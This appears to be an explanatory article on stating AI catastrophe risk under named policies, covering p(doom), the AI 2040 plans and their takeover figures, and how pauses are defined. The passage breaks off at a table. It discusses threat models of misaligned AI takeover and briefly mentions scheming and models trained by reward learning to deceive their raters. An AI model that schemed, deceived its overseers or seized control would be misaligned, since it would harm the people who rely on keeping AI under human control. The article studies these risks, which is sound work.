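# Stating AI catastrophe risk under named policies and development paths

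## What it means to state AI risk under a condition

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces the term to an inside joke in the late 2000s among rationalists, a mostly online community whose members like to put probabilities on their beliefs. Interviewers now ask AI researchers for their p(doom), and the researchers usually give a single number. The Effective Altruism Forum post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives one such number, up from its author's estimate of 3.38% about a year earlier.

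An unconditional estimate is a single probability of catastrophe that averages over everything people might do about AI. Anyone who gives one has at least implicitly judged how dangerous the technology is, whether companies will race to build it, and whether governments will intervene and do any good, and has combined these judgments. A conditional estimate holds part of this fixed by giving the probability of catastrophe if the world follows a stated policy or development path, called the condition. Two common conditions are business as usual, in which current policies and competitive pressures continue, and a coordinated pause, in which the main developers or states agree to halt or slow the development of the most advanced systems.

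Both sorts of estimate are degrees of belief rather than measured frequencies, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes to count. Adding a condition does not make an estimate better founded. Cosmos Institute contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 calculated from parish death records that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before age six. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation.

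A statement of AI risk needs to define the outcome as carefully as the condition. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a 2025 post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, describes people who give a p(doom) of about 45% while putting extinction at 20% and an AI takeover at 50%. A casual listener would take the 45% to be the chance that everyone dies. If someone compares the risk of takeover under a race with the risk of extinction under a pause, the difference reflects both the effect of the pause and the change in outcome.

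### How conditional and unconditional estimates fit together

The law of total probability connects the two. Divide the future into paths A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, drawn so that exactly one of them will happen, and write C for catastrophe. Then

P(C) = P(A₁) × P(C | A₁) + P(A₂) × P(C | A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) × P(C | Aₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". Each P(Aᵢ) is a plan weight, the probability that the world follows path Aᵢ, and each P(C | Aᵢ) is a conditional estimate. The unconditional estimate is therefore a weighted average of the conditional ones.

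Suppose two speakers consider only two paths, a continued race and a coordinated pause, and think them equally likely. The first puts the risk at 80% if the race continues and 20% under a pause, which gives an overall risk of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The second puts the risk at 50% on either path, so the overall risk is also 50%.

| | Risk if the race continues | Risk under a pause | Plan weight of a pause | Unconditional estimate |
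|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker one | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Speaker two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two speakers appear to agree when asked for their p(doom), but speaker one thinks a pause removes 60 percentage points of risk and speaker two thinks it removes none. This takes the figures as claims about what a pause would do, though they could instead describe the sort of world in which a pause tends to happen. A campaign that makes a pause one percentage point more likely would cut the overall risk by 0.6 percentage points on speaker one's figures and by nothing on speaker two's, in which case the campaigners should work on something else.

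The two speakers will also react differently to the same news. Suppose talks between the leading states collapse, and both speakers cut the plan weight of a pause from 50% to 10%. Speaker one's unconditional estimate rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and speaker two's stays at 50%. Speaker one's estimate rises entirely because of politics, since speaker one has learned nothing new about how dangerous AI is. A jump like the one from 3.38% to 17.42% could in principle come from the same kind of change, a more pessimistic view of the technology, or both, and we can't tell which from the two figures alone.

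Someone can also give a low figure while believing that AI would be very dangerous without a pause. A person who is 95% confident that a pause will happen, and who puts the risk at 5% with a pause and 80% without one, has an unconditional estimate of just under 9%. Another person might put the risk at about 9% whatever anyone does. The first person's estimate is low only because they expect other people to be worried enough to pause.

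The formula can also be used to calculate plan weights from the risks a person reports. If a third person reports 80% under a race, 20% under a pause and 70% overall, and these are the only two paths, the implied plan weight of a pause is (80 − 70) / (80 − 20), or one in six. An average must lie within the range of the numbers averaged, so someone who reports 30% under a race, 10% under a pause and 40% overall has either made a mistake or left out another path.

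People sometimes assign a probability to a policy without noticing. *are we locked into p(doom)* describes a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, whose members built a tree of the assumptions behind the statement "Dangerous AI occurs". The branch on the models' capacity had a dozen subnodes. The branch on the external environment had only two, "conducive human policy" and "sustained capacity for development", and the post says one could reasonably argue that both were already certain. Anyone who fills in the tree on that basis assigns a probability of 100% to policies that let dangerous AI happen, so the probability at the root is conditional on those policies, even though it looks unconditional.

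### Conditions about technology, about facts and about action

Many risk figures already carry a condition, but the condition often has nothing to do with policy. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, writes that people may use "p(doom)" to mean the chance that AI kills us within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or a probability that takes the arrival of a technology as given. That technology is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or superintelligence, a system far better at it than any human. A footnote adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean the chance that AI ever kills us.

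"Given AGI by 2070" is a condition about technology. It removes uncertainty about whether AGI arrives by then, but not about policy. AGI could arrive by 2070 through a reckless race or under a careful international programme, and the estimate averages over both. The condition also gives more weight to policies under which AGI is more likely to arrive by 2070. Suppose a pause and a race are equally likely, and AGI arrives by 2070 with probability 90% under the race and 30% under the pause. Only one in four of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2070 then had a pause (0.15 out of 0.60), so an estimate of the risk given AGI by 2070 mostly describes races.

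"Given that alignment is hard" is a condition about a fact. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. How hard it is depends on how such systems learn, which governments cannot decide. Conditions about facts help show why two people disagree, and they can explain a position that otherwise looks odd. Speaker two, for instance, might think that alignment is equally likely to be hopeless or trivial, and that extra time makes no difference in either case. The risk is then close to 100% if alignment is hopeless and close to zero if it is trivial, which averages to about 50% under both a race and a pause. Speaker one presumably thinks alignment is difficult but tractable, and that more years of work would help.

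The proposal to replace one p(doom) with several figures concerns conditions on action, such as "given a coordinated pause," which people could bring about or prevent. Comparing the risk with and without a pause can therefore help them decide whether to pursue one, whereas they can't choose whether alignment is hard or easy.

Careful estimates combine these types of condition. A commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* who works with such estimates says the valuable ones specify both the hidden facts about misalignment and the strategy for reducing the risk. The commenter's examples include the risk if scheming (an AI system feigning good behaviour while it pursues goals of its own) arises, the risk if it does not, and the risk if a responsible company leads its rivals by three years. An estimate that specifies only the strategy still averages over the possible facts about misalignment.

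Questions about causes resemble conditional questions but work differently. In 2021, according to an appendix to the LessWrong post, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. One of his two questions was how likely the future was to lose much of its value because humanity did too little technical safety research. An answer of 30% is the probability that humanity does too little research and that this causes disaster. A respondent could reach 30% from a 60% chance of too little research and a 50% chance that the shortfall would cause disaster, or from a 30% chance of too little research and near certainty that it would. To learn how much additional research would reduce the risk, one has to ask separately about the risk with more research and the risk with less.

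### Where the proposal came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is most often credited with starting the talk of p(doom), but he objects to the term. A LessWrong user, Orthonormal, told him that it grew naturally out of his 2022 essay "Death with Dignity", where he described humanity's remote odds of survival in logarithms. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting to change the log-odds and that he had never given an absolute number in it.

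The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. On speaker one's figures, a pause moves the odds of catastrophe from 4 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, a factor of 16. Yudkowsky preferred to measure how far an action moves the log-odds. This requires comparing a world with the action to a world without it, so his measure was conditional from the start, even where he gave no figures.

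Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered the essay's pessimism in 2023 with the phrase "success without dignity". He imagined a future in which the communities and research fields devoted to existential risk from misaligned AI hardly grow in size or influence and produce no very surprising insights. Even then, he argued, the chance of avoiding an AI takeover was better than 10%. This is a conditional estimate that puts the risk of takeover below 90% if almost no safety effort is added.

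Karnofsky reasoned that the first systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Developers trained their models mainly on human text, which could give the models humanlike concepts, and used little reinforcement learning (training by reward), which can teach a model to deceive the people who give the rewards. Companies might also add cheap safeguards for ordinary commercial reasons, such as AI "watchdogs" trained to point out danger in other systems, or adversarial testing to avoid lawsuits. Well-behaved systems would then outnumber badly behaved ones, and people could use them to research alignment, patch security holes, or demonstrate the danger clearly enough to move policymakers. Karnofsky accepted that AI might advance far past human level too fast for any of this, that ambitious goals might come with human-level ability, and that a few misaligned systems might defeat many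 aligned ones. He thought each of these less than 50% likely.

The argument is now out of date, since developers have come to rely far more on reinforcement learning, and Karnofsky himself guessed that training would move in a worse direction. His use of the estimate has held up better. He gave it to show that humanity was not "stuck at the bottom" of the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probability. Near the bottom, doubling odds of survival of 1 to 99 raises the chance only from 1% to about 2%, while in the middle the same doubling raises it from 50% to 67%. He therefore saw a better outlook under minimal effort as a reason to work harder. His condition is also narrower than "nobody does anything", since companies and governments can still react to what they see.

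Yudkowsky gave five objections to p(doom) in a thread on X, which the LessWrong post reproduces. He thinks the term fills the same psychological role as "AI timelines", the guesses about arrival dates that people used to trade at parties. His first objection is that "you want action-conditional doom", which is the source of the phrase used for the alternative. His second is that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. Third, he says the numbers are rough log-odds, and forcing intuitions into this form may distort one's own thinking. Fourth, he says most people lack the elementary training in calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often things turn out true) that would give their number meaning. Finally, he says that in practice the number works as a sort of astrological sign, which makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without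 pressure.

Stating a condition fully answers the first of Yudkowsky's complaints and partly answers the second. It distinguishes speaker one from speaker two, though two people could still agree on 80% and 20% for quite different reasons. It doesn't help untrained forecasters, who must now produce several numbers when one was already hard, and a pair of figures can become a badge as easily as a single figure can. Yudkowsky did not propose that people exchange these *action-conditional* estimates in conversation. He suggested another question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

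This question fixes an acceptable outcome and asks for the policy, whereas a conditional estimate fixes the policy and gives the risk. Two people who both put p(doom) at 50% could hardly give the same answer if one would accept tighter testing rules and the other wants a worldwide halt. Commenters complained that the question leaves open whose policy it means and how much risk may remain. The post's author likes the question but concedes that it is harder to answer than a request for a number most people already have in mind. Much of the appeal of p(doom) is that it is easy to state, and *In partial defence of p(doom)* values it as a quick way to find out where two people disagree.

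The post proposes a smaller change. People should at least separate the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon "under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. On this view, a single figure blurs two fairly different questions, how hard superintelligence is to handle and how competently humanity will handle it. In the terms of the formula, people would give one conditional estimate alongside the unconditional one. Someone who gives 90% for the first and 50% for the second expects conditions or techniques to improve a good deal in time to lower the risk, while someone who gives 50% for both expects no net help from either.

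The pair of figures doesn't show what the improvement consists of. The gap of 40 points might come from a treaty, a technical breakthrough or slow progress that leaves decades to prepare, because the condition combines timing, methods and human conduct. One commenter added that developers will build superintelligence with whatever techniques exist by then, not with present ones, so a figure that assumes present techniques could greatly overstate the danger. Listeners will also be tempted to quote that figure as the speaker's forecast for the current trajectory, which for some people is a very different number.

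## Published risk figures for named plans

The AI Futures Project, a small US nonprofit, released the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026, with separate risk figures for five named plans. The scenario's authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the organisation. The organisation's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* instead describes Plan A, the course its authors recommend, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

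The authors call Plan A a recommendation and not a prediction. They don't expect governments to adopt it, but they claim to know roughly what would happen if governments did. The scenario is therefore a conditional estimate told as a story, and its condition is generous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, describes an America that makes only good choices while every other country behaves naturally.

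The figures come from Lifland's supplement "Comparing Possible Plans". They are given here as Hamamoto (2026) reports them in *What Is AI 2040?*, as of 4 October 2026. Hamamoto works for a Japanese company that sells AI consulting, and he had to correct several misreadings in his first version. The site also keeps changing, with supplements revised as late as 23 September, so exact numbers are best checked against the current text.

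### What the plans involve

Plan A starts in 2029. Owners of large datacentres and their suppliers declare their purchases and sales of AI chips, and America and China send inspectors to each other's sites. New training runs pause while technicians fit the datacentres with devices that can verify the pause. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Research resumes in 2030, almost all of it in public, and developers scale their systems up to the level of top human experts by 2035. They then stop again to work on alignment, and move towards superintelligence only in 2040. To discourage cheating, China builds its new datacentres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country could seize the other's datacentres or force their destruction.

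Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme and uses the longer lead to work on safety. The major American AI companies merge into one project that the president ultimately controls. One variant is limited to cyberattacks and supply-chain interference, and the other includes physical attacks.

Plans C+ and C involve no sabotage. In C+, domestic regulation slows the American developers by at least two months, with help from measures such as export controls. C has no such regulation, and the leading company gives up at least a month of its lead for safety.

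Under Plan D, companies race to automate AI research and let the resulting systems build better ones at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. If less than 1% goes to safety, Lifland calls it Plan E. At the other end, Plan S halts progress at the frontier for at least a few years; in the scenario, the halt is indefinite.

| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Avoids misaligned takeover | Great future | Chance that the plan happens |
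|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | about 2 or 3 years, by variant | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | about 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | about 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: indefinite halt | no figure | no figure | no figure | counted under "Other" |

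The first three columns of figures are Lifland's medians across the different ways of implementing each plan, assuming someone attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of plan weights across five of the six authors, all except Halstead.

The two kinds of probability are easy to confuse. The 42% is Lifland's estimate of the chance of a great future if the United States attempts Plan A, but Hamamoto's first version presented it as the team's estimated chance of success. All five authors think such an attempt is unlikely. If its probability is 9%, the middle of their range, the chance that the world follows Plan A and gets a great future because of it is about 4%.

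In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with unintended goals take control from humans. Subtracting the figures for avoiding this from 100% gives takeover risks of 28% under Plan A, 50% under B, 55% under C+, 60% under C and 75% under D. Under every plan, a great future is less likely than avoiding takeover, because humans can keep control of AI systems and the future can still go badly. The authors worry that a president or chief executive with obedient superintelligent systems could become a dictator, and that rival states might go to war before that happened. On Lifland's figures, Plan B is slightly more likely than C+ to avoid takeover but no more likely to lead to a great future, presumably because sabotage risks war and the merged project concentrates power.

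The speed of the transition explains only part of the differences in risk. Plan C lasts about a month longer than Plan D and has 15 percentage points less takeover risk, while Plan C+ lasts about five months longer than Plan C and has only 5 points less. Lifland apparently attributes much of the reduction to the leading developer's willingness to stop at all, and to what it would do with the time.

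Lifland puts the takeover risk under Plan A at 28%, even though he expects far more safety research than under Plan D. He expects safety researchers to put in a million person-years during the transition under Plan A, compared with about 200 under Plan D. The computing power they can use rises from 500,000 H100-years under Plan D to 100 billion under Plan A (an H100 is a common AI chip). One reason for the remaining risk is that Lifland has put the chance of an international slowdown deal dissolving or losing much of its effect within five years at roughly 35–40%, with wide error bars. His Plan A figure therefore already includes many cases in which the deal fails.

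### How firm the figures are

Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates and describes them all as rough best guesses. He says the case for Plan A depends on the broad picture but not on the details. He is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

This combination of attitudes is reasonable because a mistake about the technology tends to shift all the rows in the same direction, so the order of the plans can be more reliable than any single figure. If alignment turns out to be easier than Lifland thinks, for example, the risk is lower in every row, and Plan A may well still come first. Reversing the order would take a more specific mistake, such as failing to foresee that negotiating with China would use up years in which developers kept racing.

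The authors have also examined the plans very unevenly. They spent most of a year on Plan A and tested it by "scenario scrutiny", which means writing a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds and seeing where the story breaks down. The day after the release, Larsen pointed out in *Plan A* (2026) that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, which makes hidden difficulties in the rivals more likely. If he is right, Plans B, C+ and C may be worse than they look, which would make the gap in the table too small. But the authors may also favor Plan A because they have spent so long on it and publicly recommend it, which would make the gap too large. The supplement offers no way to measure either bias.

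In the scenario, AI research would have been fully automated in 2030 without a deal, so Plan A, which begins in early 2029, would start in time. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that he saw about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. On his view, there is about an even chance that Plan A would begin after the dangerous period had started. Lifland's 72% was presumably not an estimate for that case.

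Plan S has no row of figures, although Lifland lists it first among the plans that might be competitive with Plan A, and one of the authors wrote in the online discussion of *AI 2040* that it "might even be better". The authors' main objection is that a halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. By then, alignment researchers would have had only today's systems to study and would have made less progress than under Plan A. The authors grant that a halt is simpler, and so harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong.

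The figures for Plan S are probably missing because the plan has no definite ending. The same author explained that the short scenarios for the alternative plans are less detailed than the main one and trail off without a specific outcome. The risk under a halt depends on how long it lasts, what people do with the time and what they do afterwards. One reader wanted to use the time to raise human intelligence by biological means, so that wiser people could decide what to build. The author replied that this was very unlikely to reach most people even in 60 years, and that enhanced researchers might just race faster. Lifland would need to settle such questions before giving Plan S a single number. Until someone does, the table supports the claim that Plan A beats B, C+, C and D, but doesn't show whether it beats a halt.

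### Combining the figures

The calculation below puts the takeover risks and plan weights into the formula for an unconditional estimate, using the midpoint of each range as that plan's weight. The midpoints add up to 89.5%, so the next column scales them up to 100%.

| Plan | Midpoint weight | Rescaled weight | Takeover risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 10.1% | 28% | 2.8 points |
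| B | 11.5% | 12.8% | 50% | 6.4 points |
| C+ | 16.5% | 18.4% | 55% | 10.1 points |
| C | 15% | 16.8% | 60% | 10.1 points |
| D | 37.5% | 41.9% | 75% | 31.4 points |
| Total | 89.5% | 100% | | about 61% |

The overall takeover risk is about 61%, and just over half of it comes from Plan D. This figure combines one author's risk estimates with the midpoints of five authors' weights, so it is nobody's stated view. Lifland himself gives Plan D a weight of only 25%. Using that weight and keeping the other midpoints lowers the total to just under 59%.

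Moving ten points of weight from Plan D to Plan A lowers the total from 61% to about 56%. Each point moved lowers the total by 0.47 points, compared with 0.27 for a point moved to A from C+ and 0.22 for one moved from B. On these figures, a campaign for Plan A reduces risk most if it persuades a government that would otherwise have let the race continue, and about half as much if that government was already going to regulate. These figures hold only if the risk under each plan stays the same when its weight changes, which may not be true if the campaign changes the kind of government that adopts the plan.

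The rescaling leaves out the other 10.5 points of weight, which belong to Plan S and the paths grouped under "Other". If those paths carried no risk, the total would be about 54%, and if they all ended in takeover, it would be 65%. The formula also requires the world to follow exactly one plan. In August 2026 the project suggested that it might be best to start with domestic regulation and try to expand it into an international agreement. A country that did this would start in C+ and end in A, so it is unclear which row it belongs in.

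### Where the authors and their critics disagree

Five authors rate Plan D as the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30% each, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. They disagree much more about its outcome. Kokotajlo puts the chance of avoiding takeover in a race at 10%, and Greenblatt at 55%.

| | Chance that Plan D happens | Takeover risk under D | Takeover risk under C |
|---|---|---|---|
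| Kokotajlo | 30% | 90% | about 70% |
| Lifland | 25% | 75% | 50–60% |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 45% | about 20% |

The comparison is a little rough because the individual figures for Plan D rest on looser assumptions than Lifland's main table, and most of those for Plan C come from the scenario's appendix. Lifland's risk estimate for Plan C is about 50% in the appendix and 60% in the supplement, which gives some idea of how much these estimates vary with the wording or the occasion.

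Kokotajlo and Greenblatt nearly agree on how likely Plan D, the race, is. Multiplying that probability by the risk under the plan adds 27 points to Kokotajlo's overall risk and about 13 to Greenblatt's, and almost the whole difference comes from how dangerous they think the race would be. Despite their very different levels of worry, they put a similar value on the modest step from Plan D to Plan C, which lowers risk by 20 points for Kokotajlo and 25 for Greenblatt.

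Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also disagree about how much the larger step, from Plan D to Plan A, would help. All the authors who gave figures put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A between 70% and 81%, so the move must add 60 to 71 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimate and only 15 to 26 by Greenblatt's. Greenblatt may think that a slowdown by one company already achieves most of what the treaty would. Both can recommend Plan A, but Greenblatt has much more reason to accept an easier plan.

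Paul Christiano co-invented one of the main methods for training chatbots and formerly headed safety at the US government's AI agency. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, a path close to Plan D. This is close to Greenblatt's 45% and well below Lifland's 75%. Christiano's condition sounds at least as reckless as Plan D, which reserves 1% of resources for safety, so he and Lifland probably disagree by at least 25 points. He calls the risk exceptionally high in a world with realistic policy responses but gives no number, so his estimates can't be used to calculate how much those responses would help.

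Many objections to Plan A are about its plan weight. In Semafor's *View*, the columnist compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists the complaint that it will never happen, and answers that anyone who believes this should work on an alternative. The authors largely concede the point by giving the plan a 3–15% chance. A low weight is a reason to doubt that work on Plan A will succeed, but it does not affect the 72%.

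A commenter in the online discussion disputes the 72% figure. Plan A controls AI by controlling the largest datacentres, but the commenter expects researchers to discover a learning method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Inspectors in Canada and Mongolia would then be monitoring the wrong machines. The commenter would make publishing such research a crime. They put the chance of extinction or the loss of real human control at 98% if the leading companies continue anything like they do now.

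Other participants replied that the plan does try to slow down new methods as well as new hardware, and that most improvements in method depend on large amounts of computing power. One also asked what would keep the American and Chinese governments to a deal if both secretly had a highly efficient method, since either could use it without the other knowing. The commenter thought extinction would probably follow within three years even in that case, and valued secrecy only for the delay. The dispute is mostly about how far efficiency can improve without large datacentres. Someone who shares the commenter's view should estimate a higher risk under Plan A than any of the authors do, and a smaller difference between the plans.

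### Kokotajlo's figures

Kokotajlo has used several figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. Hamamoto mentions a 70% figure that Kokotajlo has cited in interviews. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing one such interview, reports that he puts the odds of a future better than takeover and extinction at roughly 25–30%. The two figures are consistent if the 70% is his overall chance of catastrophe. A much lower figure, a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe under Plan A, is also attributed to him.

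A low risk under Plan A is compatible with a high overall risk. The authors give Plan A a weight of at most 15%, so it has little effect on the average. If Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate is 70%, his estimates for all the other paths must average between 72% and 80%. That range fits well with his estimates of 90% for Plan D and 70% for Plan C.

It is harder to reconcile his 15% with Lifland's 28% takeover risk under the same plan. The obvious explanation is that Kokotajlo is more optimistic about Plan A than Lifland is, but their supplement counts against it. If the authors' chances of avoiding takeover under Plan A run from 70% to 81%, their takeover risks run from 19% to 30%. Kokotajlo is one of those authors, and 15% lies below the whole range. Unless he has changed his mind, a difference between the two men can't account for all of the gap. (He has changed his mind about something: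 Lawfare notes, in presenting a podcast with him, that he soon altered his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt Plan A. But that is a plan weight.)

An AI takeover may not be a total catastrophe, since AI systems could take control and leave people alive. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article on the scenario, reports that members of the team put the chance of literal extinction from misaligned AI at 10–30%. This is far below the 61% takeover risk calculated above, which suggests that the authors expect people to survive many of the takeovers. If a little over half of the takeovers under Plan A counted as total catastrophes, Lifland's 28% would become 15%. A broad reading of "total catastrophe" would raise the figure, since it might include a permanent human dictatorship or a nuclear war without any AI takeover.

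The conditions may differ too. Lifland's figure covers attempts at Plan A, including botched ones, while Kokotajlo may be picturing a plan that governments carry through. Suppose the risk is 15% if the plan holds and 75%, as in Plan D, if it collapses into a race. A 22% chance of collapse would then give about Lifland's 28% overall. That is lower than the 35–40% chance of decline he gives for the first five years, but his figure includes deals that only lose much of their effect. A deal that collapses late would also leave the world better prepared than if it had raced from the start.

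Either explanation is enough to account for the difference, and both may be partly right. The exact wording of the question Kokotajlo answered would probably show why the figures differ. Without that wording, his 15% and Lifland's 28% shouldn't be presented as estimates of the same thing.

### Judging scenarios in words

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, compared four paths but gave no probabilities for them. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict frontier AI development, then use them to stop it. In US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Light-Touch leaves companies largely to themselves. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back one another's AI programmes by interfering with them or threatening to.

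MIRI considers the halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction and judges the risk of catastrophe on the other three paths unacceptable. The halt resembles Plan S in *AI 2040*, Light-Touch resembles Plan D, and Plan B has elements of both MIRI's national project and its sabotage path. None of MIRI's four paths quite matches Plan A, in which countries build the same means of control but use them to slow and temporarily pause AI research, eventually letting it continue to superintelligence.

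MIRI's verbal judgement has some advantages. Readers can't mistake it for a precise estimate, and MIRI could rank a halt first without deciding how the halt would end, a question that may have kept Plan S out of Lifland's table. A verbal judgement can also reflect arguments that a single column of takeover risks would leave out. MIRI considered misuse, war and lasting authoritarian rule as well as loss of control, and argued that people who doubt the danger from misaligned AI would still benefit from having an off switch, for example against terrorism.

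But the words don't show how much risk would remain after a halt. Someone who thinks a halt cuts the risk from 95% to 60% and someone who thinks it cuts the risk from 40% to 2% could both endorse MIRI's conclusion. The words also don't show how much the three rejected paths differ, which matters to anyone who thinks a halt is unachievable and must choose among them. Lifland's figures, 60% for a slowdown by the leading company and 75% for an open race, imply that such a person should greatly prefer the slowdown. Someone who knows only that both are unacceptable can't tell whether the difference is large enough to justify working for a slowdown.

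## Defining "business as usual", "a pause" and other conditions

Before *AI 2040* used plan letters, Greenblatt (2025) had sorted plans from A to E by the political will behind them and the time it would allow. His Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and ten years of safety work. In Plan B the US government secures one to three years for this work, and in Plan C a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for it. In Plan D a small team does the work inside a company with little interest in it, and in Plan E hardly anyone tries. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

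Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, whose figures for its own Plan A imply a takeover risk of 19–30%. He may have grown more pessimistic in between, but the two versions of Plan A are defined differently, and that alone could explain the rise from 7%.

### Eight details that change the risk

The risk under a policy depends on who acts, what they do, when they start, how long they continue, how well they comply, how others respond, what AI systems can do by then, and what happens after the policy ends. The phrase "a coordinated pause" specifies almost none of this, and both columns of the table describe something that could fairly be called one.

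| | Six-month pause by US companies | Verified ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The leading American developers | The United States, China and other states with large datacentres |
| What they do | Stop training models larger than their current best | Stop all work on more capable systems |
| When it starts | Next month | When AI systems can do most AI research |
| How long it lasts | Six months | Ten years |
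| How well they obey | Public promises, no inspections | Inspectors find most violations within weeks |
| How others respond | Chinese developers carry on | States outside the deal can't buy advanced chips |
| What AI can do by then | Write most of a developer's code, under human direction | Run research projects with little human help |
| What follows | Every company resumes at once | Work resumes in steps, each after safety tests |

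A person who puts the risk at 60% if the race continues might say 25% for the halt and 59% for the six-month pause. They might even say 62% for the pause, because they expect Chinese developers to use the time to catch up, leaving the most careful American company with a smaller lead and so less time for safety work. *When AI builds itself*, an essay the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, also warns about slowdowns that let the least cautious developers catch up.

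The six-month column resembles the pause that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, requested in a 2023 open letter. Felstead writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. A binding agreement would help with that, but it might break the law, because American courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification.

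Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, it runs little legal risk but can drop out at any time. Separate contracts with a common auditor are harder to leave but also harder to defend in court, and a formal agreement is riskier still. Congress could remove most of the legal problem by ordering the pause. A forecaster told only that US companies will pause for six months doesn't know which arrangement to assume, and some would hold much better than others.

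The effect of a pause also depends on which activity stops. Companies could stop training large models but keep buying chips and testing new methods on small ones. They would then train the next large model with six months of saved-up improvements, and capabilities would jump instead of climbing gradually. Hahn, in *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, objects that nuclear arms control managed deployment through treaties and inspections and never paused physics research. A ban on deployment would be easier to model on those treaties than a ban on training, but it would offer less protection against a system that escapes from the company that trained it.

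The starting date of a pause matters because capabilities change fast. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI systems can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a pause that began a year later would begin with systems that can handle tasks eight times as long. Researchers would have better systems to study, and those systems could perhaps do much of the safety research, but a mistake about when the danger begins would do more harm. A six-month pause would hold back one and a half doublings, a factor of about 2.8, even if everyone obeyed and nobody made up the lost ground afterwards.

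Compliance with a pause is hard to verify. Anthropic notes that developers can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) adds that governments could not enforce a pause against a large state even if they reliably caught it cheating. A "verified halt" therefore means that the parties would detect a violation, and the forecaster still has to judge how they would respond.

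States outside an agreement may also work around it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* cites American controls on advanced chips. Within a year of Washington tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. This is good evidence that a rival will look for substitutes, but it does not show how much faster China would have progressed without the controls. It is weaker evidence about how China would behave under a deal it had signed.

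Hahn's main complaint is about how a pause would end. Anthropic accepts that a pause needs agreed conditions for starting and ending, and someone to judge whether they have been met, but it leaves all of these open. Hahn asks what alignment research would have to achieve before development could resume, and argues that without such criteria a pause is only a deferral. A deferral may still be valuable if people use the time. Almost by definition, the risk from new systems is low during any halt that developers comply with, and most of the danger comes afterwards. A forecaster's figure for "the risk under a pause" is therefore ambiguous, because it could cover the ten years of the halt or the rest of the century.

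### Plans attempted, adopted and carried out

A government attempts a treaty when it sets out to negotiate one. The parties adopt it when they sign and the rules take effect, and they carry it out well if they obey the rules for the intended time and use that time sensibly. Suppose an attempt has a 40% chance of leading to adoption, and the parties then have a 60% chance of carrying the treaty out well. Suppose also the risk of catastrophe is 75% if the talks fail, 50% if the parties adopt the treaty but carry it out badly, and 10% if they carry it out well.

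| What the estimate takes as given | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
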